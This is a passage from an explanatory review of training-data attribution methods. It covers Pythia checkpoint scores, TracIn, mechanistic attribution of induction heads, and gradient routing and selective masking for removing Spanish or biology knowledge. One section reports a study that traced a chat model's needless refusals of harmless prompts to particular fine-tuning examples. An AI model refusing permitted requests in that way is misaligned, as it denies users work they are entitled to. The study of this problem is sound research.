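To test the checkpoint formula, Nishida and colleagues retrained three 1,000-step stretches of the 70-million-weight model and saved the weights at every step. The correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.62 for the stretch starting at step 1,000, 0.81 for the one starting at step 10,000 and 0.95 for the one starting at step 100,000. The approximation improves because the weights move less between checkpoints later in training. The researchers did not repeat this check on a larger model, because it takes too much computation.

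They also replaced the final weights of the 1.4-billion-weight model with earlier checkpoints and compared the new scores with the originals. The table gives averages over five intervals, starting at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000.

| Checkpoint used as endpoint | Rank correlation with original scores | Shared top 5% | Shared bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30,000 | −0.554 | 6.4% | 14.8% |
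| Step 70,000 | −0.174 | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Step 120,000 | 0.566 | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| Step 140,000 | 0.997 | 97.2% | 96.4% |

Stopping the run 3,000 steps earlier would hardly have changed the rankings. The figures for the earlier endpoints are harder to interpret because the averages include intervals after the endpoint. Four of the five intervals come after step 30,000. In those, an update scores well against the step-30,000 checkpoint by undoing what the model has learned since, so a negative correlation is unsurprising. Averaging over only the intervals before each endpoint would be a fairer test.

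### TracIn and the choice of query

The closest prediction-level method is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It adds up how much the loss on a query falls in the steps that use a given training example. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate η and one example per step, the fall in one step is approximately η∇L(query)ᵀ∇L(example). The practical version evaluates this product only at saved checkpoints:

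TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of η∇L(query)ᵀ∇L(example)

An example's update is −η∇L(example), so each term is the dot product of that update with −∇L(query), the direction that reduces the query's loss fastest. Nishida and colleagues use the direction to the final weights instead, which can reverse the ranking of two updates. If the gradient of a query's loss is (−1, 0), the update (0.3, 0.4) reduces the loss by about 0.3 and (0.4, −0.3) reduces it by about 0.4, but their endpoint scores are 4.75 and −0.25.

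When the query is the training example itself, each term becomes η‖∇L(example)‖². Garima and colleagues call the sum of these terms "self-influence". Self-influence measures an effect on a prediction, but each term is also the squared length of the example's weight change divided by η, so the two kinds of attribution coincide here. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because their gradients are large. In one test, Garima and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10 per cent of the CIFAR10 training images. More than 80 per cent of these images appeared in the first fifth of the self-influence ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions and one other method.

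The endpoint score subtracts a similar quantity. If the updates in a batch are at right angles, the penalty ΔₖᵀΔ equals ‖Δₖ‖², and Nishida and colleagues argue that this lowers the scores of mislabelled examples. The effect is probably small for most of training, because the penalty involves one step and the other term involves all the remaining movement.

They also computed TracIn-style scores for the 1.4-billion-weight model, using the loss on new passages from each of four domains: literature, science, computing and hobbies. Training examples from the same domain as the new passages were especially common among the highest scores early in training, most clearly for science. When the new passages came from literature or hobbies, science and computing examples were common among the lowest scores. The rankings depended heavily on the domain of the new passages and did not consistently show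 the shift from literature to science.

This could mean that the distance to the final weights captures general progress that a query about a single domain misses. The comparison covered only single domains, but a query can also be general, such as the average loss on a broad sample of new text. If the shift also appeared with that loss, it would be better evidence that the highest-scoring passages improve the model as a whole.

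### Equal functions at different distances

A distance between weights depends on the coordinates, as the weight table for the regression did. For example, take the ReLU network f(x) = b × ReLU(a × x), with a, b and x all positive, so the output is abx. The weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6x. The derivative of the output is bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b, so a training example whose target is higher than the output pushes a and b in the ratio 3:2 from the first pair of weights and 6:1 from the second.

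Suppose the example has x = 1 and target 7, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01. A gradient step from (2, 3) moves the weights to (2.03, 3.02) and raises the output from 6 to 6.13. A step from (1, 6) moves them to (1.06, 6.01) and raises the output from 6 to 6.37, an increase nearly three times as large. *Path-SGD* (2015) describes this as a general weakness of gradient descent, which can greatly enlarge small weights and leave large ones almost unchanged.

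The difference can persist to the end of training. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) compares networks of eight neurons that start with the same features and the same predictions. If every neuron starts with the same balance between input and output weights, all eight share the learned feature equally. If one neuron starts with a relatively large output weight and the rest with relatively small ones, that neuron learns the feature alone and the others' contributions vanish. Both networks end with the same predictions, but scoring their training examples would measure progress towards very different weights. Wang's proof concerns a small network with one feature to learn, so it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

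An endpoint score can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the one-neuron model is at (2, 3) and training will end at (1, 6). The outputs are already correct, but the squared distance to the final weights is 10. An update to (2.03, 3.02) reduces the squared distance to 9.94 and scores about +0.06, although it moves the output away from its final value. Plain gradient descent with very small steps could not get from (2, 3) to (1, 6), because it keeps a² − b² constant. Adam, which Biderman and colleagues used for Pythia, does not have this restriction.

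If an analyst halves a and doubles b in every checkpoint of one run, the checkpoint formula gives the same scores, because each gradient entry changes by the inverse of the factor applied to its weight. But the score becomes unreliable when the balance between weights drifts during a run, or when an analyst compares runs with different balances.

Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their distance depends on the parameterization and doesn't directly measure behaviour. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) found that for most of an image classifier's training, the distance the weights moved between epochs was negatively correlated with the change in the outputs. So the peak in the average score around step 40,000 doesn't show that the language model's behaviour was changing fastest then.

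They suggest measuring the distance between the models' predictions instead, or using information geometry, which can weight each direction by its effect on the outputs, as the Fisher matrix does. In the one-neuron example, the squared difference from the final output at x = 1 rises from 0 to 0.017 after the update, so the score would correctly be negative. This requires choosing inputs on which to compare the models, so the score would again depend on queries, though they could be a broad sample.

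It would also take much more computation for a large language model. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate the average difference between two networks' outputs with less computation, storing only one number per neuron, but it is for ReLU networks. One could also measure distance in quantities that rescaling doesn't change, such as the product ab. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes training algorithms based on this idea.

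### Scoring an Adam run with a plain-gradient formula

The score for a whole step is exact with any optimizer, but splitting it among examples assumes plain gradient descent. Adam divides the update to each weight by a different number, which can change the sign of an example's score. Suppose the model is at (0, 0) and the final weights are at (3, 4). An example whose share of the step is (0.4, −0.3) makes no progress towards the final weights. If Adam divides the first entry by 4 and the second by 1, the share becomes (0.1, −0.3) and points away from the final weights. If the divisors are swapped, it becomes (0.4, −0.075) and points towards them.

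Studies of changes in loss suggest that using the wrong formula might make scores much less accurate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* compared scores with the effect of leaving an example out of one step and repeating the rest of the run. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rank correlation was 0.372 for a plain-gradient formula and 0.734 for one that follows AdamW. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the figures were 0.330 and 0.665 at the lowest learning rate tested.

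*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller error over single steps. Within one Adam run, plain-gradient scores correlated at 0.84 with the actual one-step changes in loss, compared with more than 0.99 for scores that follow Adam. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.058 between examples' Shapley values in two separate runs, one with Adam and one with plain gradient descent. This figure is less relevant to Pythia because it compares two runs rather than two ways of scoring the same run.

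The check on the 70-million-weight model tests the use of checkpoints but not the treatment of Adam, because its "exact" scores are also computed by dividing each step among training examples as if the optimizer were plain gradient descent.

### Changing the data mixture

Some developers already use more mathematics and code late in training. Nishida and colleagues think their results support this practice, but they didn't train a model on a different mixture, and they say the effect on performance needs a direct test. Science passages also differ from literary ones in difficulty, and the scores don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of subject matter.

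Such a test would be feasible on Pythia. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the models' gender bias on a targeted benchmark. Researchers could similarly restart from a late checkpoint with more science or more literature. They would have to compare the resulting models by their losses or test results, because each mixture would lead to different final weights and the endpoint scores would therefore have different reference points.

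## Tracing attention heads to the text that formed them

A training step can bring a model's weights closer to their final values without bringing its behaviour closer to its final behaviour. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing a part of the model with a known function and asking which training examples improved that function. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) did this for attention heads in small language models, then retrained the models to check the results. Its method, MDA, uses only the weights of one head, but it scores passages by their effect on what that head does.

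### What an induction head does

Most of their tests concern induction heads, which help a model repeat sequences from earlier in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...". At the second "cat", an induction head attends to the word that followed the first one and makes "sat" more likely to come next. This also works for words that never appeared together in the training data, because the head copies from the current text.

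The mechanism takes two heads in different layers, so a model needs at least two layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds information about the preceding word to each position, so the position of "sat" now includes the information that "cat" came before it. The induction head then attends to a position that follows "cat". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that induction heads form very early in training in models of any size, given two layers and more than one head.

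To detect these heads, researchers use random tokens, for which a model has no memorized phrases. They write down s random tokens and then repeat all but the last. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the usual score:

prefix-matching score = (1 / (s − 1)) × sum over i from 1 to s − 1 of A(s + i, i + 1)

A(q, k) is the share of the head's attention at position q that goes to position k. For the sequence K P T M K P T, s is 4. The head should attend from the second K to the first P, from the second P to the first T, and from the second T to the M. If these shares of attention are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.6.

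A high score shows that a head attends to the right place, but Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head to make the token there more likely.

### From a head to a list of passages

The first step in MDA is to select a head and the stretch of training in which it forms, when its prefix-matching score typically rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the Pythia model with 14 million weights, Chen, Luo and Pan selected the fourth head of the fourth layer and steps 1,000 to 1,999. They scored all 1,024,000 passages from those steps, because a random sample might have missed a few rare but important ones.

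They then took Koh and Liang's second formula and restricted the gradients and the curvature to the head's weights. A head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices control where it attends, and the value and output matrices control what it adds to the model's calculation.

Finally, they replaced the loss on a query with a probe, f, which measures how well the head does its job:

score of passage z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

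For an induction head, the probe uses repeated random tokens. At each position, it measures how much the head's output directly raises the model's score for the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. It sums these amounts over each sequence and averages the sums over many sequences. A training passage has a positive score if giving it more emphasis would raise the probe. For previous-token heads, the probe is the average share of attention on the preceding position, and only the query and key weights count.

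The target is therefore the head's function, and its weights matter only through their effect on that function. Doubling a head's value vectors and halving its output matrix, for example, would leave the probe unchanged. In the equation Y = VᵀJ, MDA keeps only the rows of J for one head, and V holds the gradient of the probe. ExPLAIND, by contrast, divides a prediction among a model's components but doesn't measure what each component does.

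### Estimating the curvature of one head

In the 14-million-weight model, a single head's query and key matrices have 8,192 weights in total, so their curvature table has about 67 million entries. Chen, Luo and Pan approximate the table with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues had used for the MLP layers of language models.

At each position in the text, a weight's gradient is the product of the weight's input and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC therefore starts with two small tables for each matrix, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at the outputs vary together. For the query and key matrices here, the tables have 128 × 128 and 64 × 64 entries, about 20,000 in total. Multiplying an entry from one table by an entry from the other estimates how the gradients of two weights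 vary together.

This estimate assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the square of an input is 8 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and the square of an output gradient is 0.5 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The averages are 4 and 0.25, so the estimated curvature for the weight between them is 1. But the average of their product is 2 if the two are always large at the same time, and 0 if they never are.

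EK-FAC corrects this by using the small tables only to choose directions in weight space. It then measures the average squared gradient along each direction on real passages. To apply H⁻¹, it splits the probe's gradient into components along these directions and divides each component by the average for that direction.

Chen, Luo and Pan treat the query and key matrices as one block because attention depends on their product. They score the value and output matrices separately and add the three results, which leaves out interactions between where the head attends and what it writes. The formula also assumes training has reached a minimum, but these models had barely begun training. The scores are therefore rough estimates, and the evidence for them comes from retraining.

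### Deleting and repeating the top passages

In the retraining tests, Chen, Luo and Pan used four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, and kept the original settings and data order. In one set of runs, they deleted the highest-scoring passages by ignoring their gradients. In another, they inserted extra copies of these passages at a chosen step. For the smallest model, they deleted or repeated 100,000 passages, about a tenth of those in the window. For the largest, they deleted 80,000 of 819,200 passages but repeated 100,000, slightly more than their stated limit of 10 per cent.

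In all four models, deleting the top passages delayed or weakened the induction head, while deleting the same number of random passages made little difference. Repeating the top passages made the head form sooner than repeating random ones did. Tests on previous-token heads showed the same pattern.

But the runs ended with similar scores, so the other passages were enough to form the head eventually. The results support the claim that the top passages affect when the head forms, which is weaker than Chen, Luo and Pan's description of them as necessary for its development.

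Repeating the top passages initially lowered the induction score in the two larger models. Chen, Luo and Pan interpret this as a sign of faster development. In support, they cite a longer run of the smallest model without repeated passages, but its score fluctuated after its peak, so the run doesn't explain an early drop.

Other checks support the choice of passages. The researchers built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the top passages, and with similar subject matter and predictability. Inserting it had less effect than inserting the top passages, so MDA does more than find repeated pairs and triples. Passages selected with a simpler probe, which measured only where the head attended, were also less effective.

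They also tested whether the head helped the smallest model complete a repeated sequence. They gave the model a random sequence A B C, some filler text, and then A B again, and measured how much its score for C fell when they switched the head off. This measure and the prefix-matching score ranked the runs in the same order.

### Repetitive text throughout training

Many of the top passages would look like junk to a person. They include computer code, mathematical text in LaTeX, database exports, XML files in which long blocks of encoded data recur with small changes, and one passage that repeats the letters "Aczg" over and over. Copying from earlier in the passage would reduce the loss on many of the tokens, so it makes sense that these passages strengthen the head.

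The top 10 per cent of passages account for up to half of the total influence. Chen, Luo and Pan divided the window into 100-step intervals and found high-scoring passages spread evenly across it, even though the head's score rose sharply. This is evidence against the idea that induction heads form when a model happens to encounter a cluster of very repetitive passages.

They also replaced the high-scoring passages in steps 1,400 to 1,499 of the smallest model's training with top passages from different stages. Passages from around steps 1,000, 1,300 and 1,900 all worked better than random replacements. The order of the data therefore seems to matter less than how much repetition the model has been trained on.

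In a further test, they ignored the gradients of a random 95 per cent of passages, and the head's score still increased. This is plausible because about 51 of the 1,024 passages in a Pythia batch remained at each step, with roughly the usual proportion of repetitive text. Adam also adjusts for the size of the gradients, so smaller total gradients don't necessarily mean smaller steps. The test shows that the head doesn't depend on a few particular passages, but it may still need repetition to form.

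Şahin and colleagues came closer to testing that. They trained models with 1 billion weights and ignored the loss on every token that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier copy of the preceding token and copying what followed it, which was 31.7 per cent of all tokens. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and at the end of training they were 66 per cent less accurate than an ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. Ignoring the loss on the same number of random tokens had almost no effect on this accuracy in the first 5,000 steps. So the heads can form without the most repetitive tenth of passages for a while, but they do much worse if training almost never rewards copying.

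### A mechanism more than a location

MDA ranks passages separately for each head, so it could in principle show why one particular head became an induction head, but the rankings for different induction heads are similar. In the 14-million-weight model, Chen, Luo and Pan compared the top passages for the three strongest induction heads with those for three other heads. The induction heads' lists overlapped heavily with each other and much less with the other heads' lists. They also scored the top 100,000 passages for one induction head on every head, and the scores were about ten times as high for induction heads as for most others.

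Retraining after deleting or repeating passages chosen for one head also changed the scores of the other induction heads. This is better evidence than the overlap, which might partly come from using the same kind of probe for each head.

The data therefore seem to determine whether the model learns to copy more than they determine which heads do the copying. Tracing the fourth head of the fourth layer to its training data gives a list of repetitive passages, but nearly the same list would explain the other induction heads. Which heads become induction heads may depend mostly on the starting values of the weights, as the choice of neuron did in Wang's small ReLU networks. Chen, Luo and Pan don't report whether the same heads become induction heads when training on the same data starts from different values.

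The location was also less stable in their largest retrained model. In the 14-million-weight model, an intervention changed the heads' scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-weight model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, as if they had taken over its role. A developer who tracked only that first head might conclude that the intervention had weakened copying in general.

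### Copying and other kinds of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a prompt to predict what comes later. They found that the heads form at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improves. In small models, switching the heads off reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, their evidence was mostly correlational.

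Chen, Luo and Pan tested the connection by changing the training data. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so a more negative value means the model gains more from the earlier text. Deleting the top passages for the induction head reduced this gain, and repeating them increased it. They call this direct causal evidence for the proposal, but accept that other factors might be involved. For example, the passages train the whole model and could improve its use of earlier text in other ways.

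The larger problem is that this measure mostly reflects copying. When Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying, a similar measure got worse during training, but the models could still do tasks that copying can't solve. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model has to produce "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy on 34 such tasks, with ordinary prompts and with prompts whose examples never contain the correct answer.

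| Training | Ordinary prompts | Answer never in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| No reward for copying | 19.5% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model's lead with ordinary prompts seems to come partly from tasks with few possible answers, where the right answer often appears in the examples. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the loss measure using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the model trained without a reward for copying.

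The retraining tests in Chen, Luo and Pan show that the same passages strengthen both induction heads and the model's ability to exploit repetition, but not that these passages help it infer a new task from examples.

### Making repetitive text on purpose

If the useful property of the passages is their structure, artificial text with the same structure should also work. Chen, Luo and Pan gave the top 2,000 passages from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote a program to generate text from each. They added between 10,000 and 100,000 generated passages to the training data of the four models. The table shows the induction scores at the end of the window.

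| Model being trained | Model that supplied the templates | Score without synthetic text | Score with synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 14 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 14 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 14 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |
| 160 million | 160 million | 0.508 | 0.521 |

For the largest model, templates from the smallest one worked better than its own. This fits the idea that the passages support a mechanism common to all the models, and it means a developer could look for useful text with a small model, which takes less compute. The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so it's hard to tell how reliable the differences are.

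In a separate test on the smallest model, synthetic text worked better than the real top passages when the researchers inserted 50,000 or fewer passages. With 100,000, the real passages worked better, perhaps because the templates had become too repetitive. In three of the models, adding synthetic text had no clear effect on general language loss or knowledge of facts.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, give a reason for caution about the practical value of these gains. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on natural text, either alone or mixed with simple synthetic snippets, each made of 20 random tokens and an exact copy of them. Models of the same size got the same amount of computation. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers. But the snippets did not consistently improve the models'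 ability to do tasks from a few examples, and at 1 billion weights the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of 19 simple tasks.

They also switched off the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores (at least one per layer). In the smallest model, this lowered accuracy on the simple tasks by 22.6 per cent after training on natural text and by 4.9 per cent after training with the copied snippets, so the extra induction activity seems to have been partly redundant. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting natural text, though less so in larger models.

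These snippets were cruder than the templates in Chen, Luo and Pan, and they replaced some natural text, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But a higher induction score does not show that a model has become more capable, or even that it relies more on its induction heads.

### Earlier heads and larger models

MDA counts only a passage's direct effect on the chosen head, so it gives no credit to a passage that helps the head without changing its weights. For example, an induction head depends on a previous-token head, and a passage can help the induction head by improving the previous-token head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found this kind of dependence by holding parts of a small model's activity fixed during training on synthetic data. They identified three interacting subcircuits that together produced the sudden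 formation of induction heads.

Chen, Luo and Pan considered adding up influence along the whole path, but then they could not have told whether a passage mattered for its effect on the previous-token head itself or for what that head passes on. The retraining tests don't separate the two either. Deleting a passage removes its effect on every weight in the model, so the resulting delay includes effects through other heads. The tests show that the chosen passages help induction heads form, but not that they do so mainly through the weights MDA examined.

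The researchers also applied MDA to two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, which took 80 and 384 hours respectively on an Nvidia A100 chip. The top passages included lists of words in alphabetical order, numbered episode titles and tables of monthly figures. These repeat a pattern more often than they repeat exact words, which may mean copying heads in larger models respond to more abstract repetition.

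But retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so no one has tested whether these passages affected the heads. The results for the smaller models don't show whether they did, especially since the heads in the 160-million-weight model already behaved differently from those in the smallest one. A list of repetitive passages would also look plausible for an induction head even if it were wrong.

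### Concepts in image networks

In an earlier study, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about concepts in image classifiers. They trained copies of ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They studied two concepts, snakes and a visual pattern in which fine detail meets a smoother area, such as pomegranate seeds against a plain background.

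To locate a concept, they trained a linear probe on each of several layers. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the layer's outputs whether an image contains the concept, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Unlike the probe in MDA, it tests what information a layer contains, not whether the network uses it. They then used TRAK to score every training image by its influence on the probe's predictions.

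For snakes, the top images for an early layer had snake-like textures, while those for deeper layers showed whole snakes. Different training images therefore seemed to matter for different layers, which might suggest that particular images build the concept in particular parts of the network.

Retraining did not support this. Konz and colleagues removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, trained new networks, and fitted new probes to ResNet-18's third main block of layers, where both concepts had been strongest on average. The probes' accuracy did not change, even for probes limited to a few of the block's outputs. The researchers concluded that the concepts stay in the same place and that the network learns them from a wide range of images.

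This is consistent with induction heads eventually forming without their top passages, but the test has several weaknesses. The researchers still trained the new probes on the full set of concept images, including any they had removed from the network's training data. The test set for the second concept had only 20 images, so a small change in accuracy could easily go unnoticed. An unchanged result could also mean that TRAK had failed to find the most important images. Chen, Luo and Pan had better evidence that their top passages mattered, because deleting them had an effect that deleting random passages did not.

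### From heads to a policy for refusing

Induction heads are unusual because researchers know what they do and how to test them. For more complicated behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, researchers may not know which units to examine. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) therefore used a simple formula that approximates the behaviour in place of the head, and looked for the training examples that changed the formula.

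They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with about 3 billion weights. First they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept 75 of its 12,288 features, choosing those whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a regression that predicts the log probability of a reply beginning with "I can't" from the activity of these features:

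W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X holds the activity of each feature on each prompt, Y holds the log probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that limits the size of the coefficients in W. Habibi and colleagues call W the model's symbolic policy.

For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took one gradient step and measured the changes in X and Y. They then calculated the resulting change in W and split it into a part caused by the change in X and a part caused by the change in Y. The two parts mean different things. Suppose a single feature has an activity of 1 on every prompt, every log probability is −2, and there is no penalty, so the coefficient is −2. If a training example moves the log probabilities to −1, the coefficient becomes −1. It also becomes −1 if the feature's activity doubles and the log probabilities stay at −2, but in that case the model is no more likely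 to refuse than before.

One training example contained a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it moved the coefficient for violent scenes towards refusal, by 0.298. It also moved the coefficient for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, by 0.532, and the one for copyright requests slightly towards compliance. The researchers used such side effects to find examples that might be teaching the model the wrong thing.

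They then fine-tuned the model with and without the suspect examples and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They used another language model to classify each reply as a refusal or not.

| Training examples | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Without those flagged by a numerical rule | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
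| Without those rejected after human review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

Removing examples after human review reduced needless refusals, while the model still refused almost all the harmful prompts. Removing examples by the numerical rule alone made little difference. Habibi and colleagues didn't test removing the same number of examples at random, and a model might refuse less anyway when trained on fewer examples of refusal. They also used a single random seed, and the prompts used to choose examples overlapped with those used for testing.

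The formula is a weak approximation. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for always predicting compliance. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, its accuracy was 63.9 per cent, compared with a baseline of 50 per cent.

Its coefficients are also hard to interpret. Most of the largest are negative, including some for harmful subjects, and Habibi and colleagues take several of these as signs of gaps in the model's safety training. But the regression has no constant term, feature activity is never negative, and log probabilities are never above zero, so the formula needs some negative coefficients whatever the model has learned. The largest positive coefficient in one of the main experiments belongs to a feature that is more active when the model complies. The researchers think this coefficient offsets the others.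 As with the weights in the four-point regression, an example's effect on one of these coefficients depends on which other features the formula includes.

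## Deciding in advance which data change which weights

Chen, Luo and Pan could find the passages that strengthen induction heads, but not what determines which heads become induction heads. A developer who wants to delete an ability needs to know which weights to delete. One solution is to choose those weights before training and let only certain data change them. Some entries in the weight table are then zero by design, and the developer has a reason to care about the chosen weights.

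### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. Training calculates gradients backwards through the network, from the loss to the first layer. Gradient routing multiplies them at chosen points by a number that depends on the training example. A 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a 0 blocks it, so the example can't change earlier weights through that path. The model still uses all its weights to process the example.

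In the first test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits to 32 numbers and reconstructed the images from them. Gradients from the digits 0 to 4 could pass only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from 5 to 9 only through the last 16. A separate decoder, trained on the last 16 alone, could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

The method also affected data that the researchers hadn't routed. In a language model with 303 million weights, they sent the gradients for predicting the word "California" through just one of the numbers that each middle layer passes to the next. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

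Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that training on the routed data creates features that also reduce the model's errors on related data, so other weights are less likely to learn the same thing. If this is right, a developer could remove an ability even when only some of the relevant data are labelled. Filtering by the same labels would leave every unlabelled example in the training set.

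Researchers tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted to make it bad at stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up 20 per cent of the data. They added extra neurons, routed gradients from these stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When some of the stories had no label, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

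The damage was greater in a model with 700 million weights, where the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on biology text. After they briefly trained the model on web text and two biology passages, the loss was still 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on biology text, so some of the biology was harder to recover.

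### Splitting the weights in two

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted knowledge. The weights of these units are removable, and they keep all the others. Training treats each kind of data differently:

1. On examples labelled as unwanted, the whole model runs and the software calculates every gradient as usual. It then sets the gradients of the retained weights to zero before the update.
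2. On examples confidently labelled as harmless, the removable weights are zero while the model runs. Only the retained weights change, and they learn to work without the others.
3. On all other examples, training is normal.

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero for good. The weight table then has a simple pattern:

| Training data | Updates retained weights | Updates removable weights |
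|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | No | Yes |
| Labelled as harmless | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Yes | Yes |

Each "No" is a zero in the running account, but the removal effect may not be zero. Suppose the model y = (r + f)x has one retained weight, r, and one removable weight, f, both starting at 0. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. An example labelled as unwanted, with x = 1 and target 2, raises f to 0.2 and leaves r at 0. An unlabelled example with the same input and target now has an error of 1.8, so it raises both weights by 0.18. Without the first example, the error would have been 2 and r would have risen by 0.2. The labelled example therefore makes r 0.02 lower, even though it never updates r. Cloud and colleagues describe this effect, in which r changes less because f already supplies part of the answer.

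### Why the mask goes on the weights

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, the numbers that units pass to each other, while Shilov and colleagues masked the gradients of the weights. In a small network that illustrates the difference, a weight w multiplies the input, 1, to give z. Two units calculate h₁ = u₁z and h₂ = u₂z, and the output is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂. The retained weights are u₁ and v₁, and the removable ones are w, u₂ and v₂. If u₁ is −2 and every other weight is 1, the output is −1. If the target is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at the output is −1.

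Blocking the gradient at h₁ stops the example from changing u₁. But v₁ comes after the block, so it still has a gradient of −1 × −2 = 2, and the unwanted example changes a retained weight. The block also distorts the update to w. The true gradient for w is −1 × (−2 + 1) = 1, so w should fall. Without the path through h₁, the gradient is −1, so w rises instead. On its own, this change moves the output further from the target.

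Masking the weights avoids both problems. The software calculates the full gradient first, so w still gets the correct gradient of 1, and then sets the gradients of u₁ and v₁ to zero.

The choice made a large difference when Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. With activation masking, the model finished with losses that a model trained without the biology articles had reached about a fifth of the way through its training.

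### Removing Spanish and biology

In their first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. Even with 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the final loss on Spanish was almost as high as in a model that had never seen any. A model trained on filtered data was better at Spanish when the filter missed the same 1 per cent. The model with reserved weights had a higher loss on English than the filtered model, about the same as the filtered model had after 80 per cent of its training.

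To measure how much Spanish leaked into the retained weights, they trained ordinary models on English with varying amounts of Spanish. With 20 per cent of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled, the masked model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore about 0.7 per cent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models.

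These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the model still has much of the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons but not when measuring leakage.

The Wikipedia model had 254 million weights, and 3.7 per cent of its training text came from biology articles. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed those articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They converted each loss into the computation an ordinary model would need to reach it. On biology, the masked model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 99 per cent less computation. The figures for the two filters were 95 and 96 per cent.

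The table gives the same measure for other subjects. It also shows how many steps of further training each model took to match the ordinary model's loss on biology.

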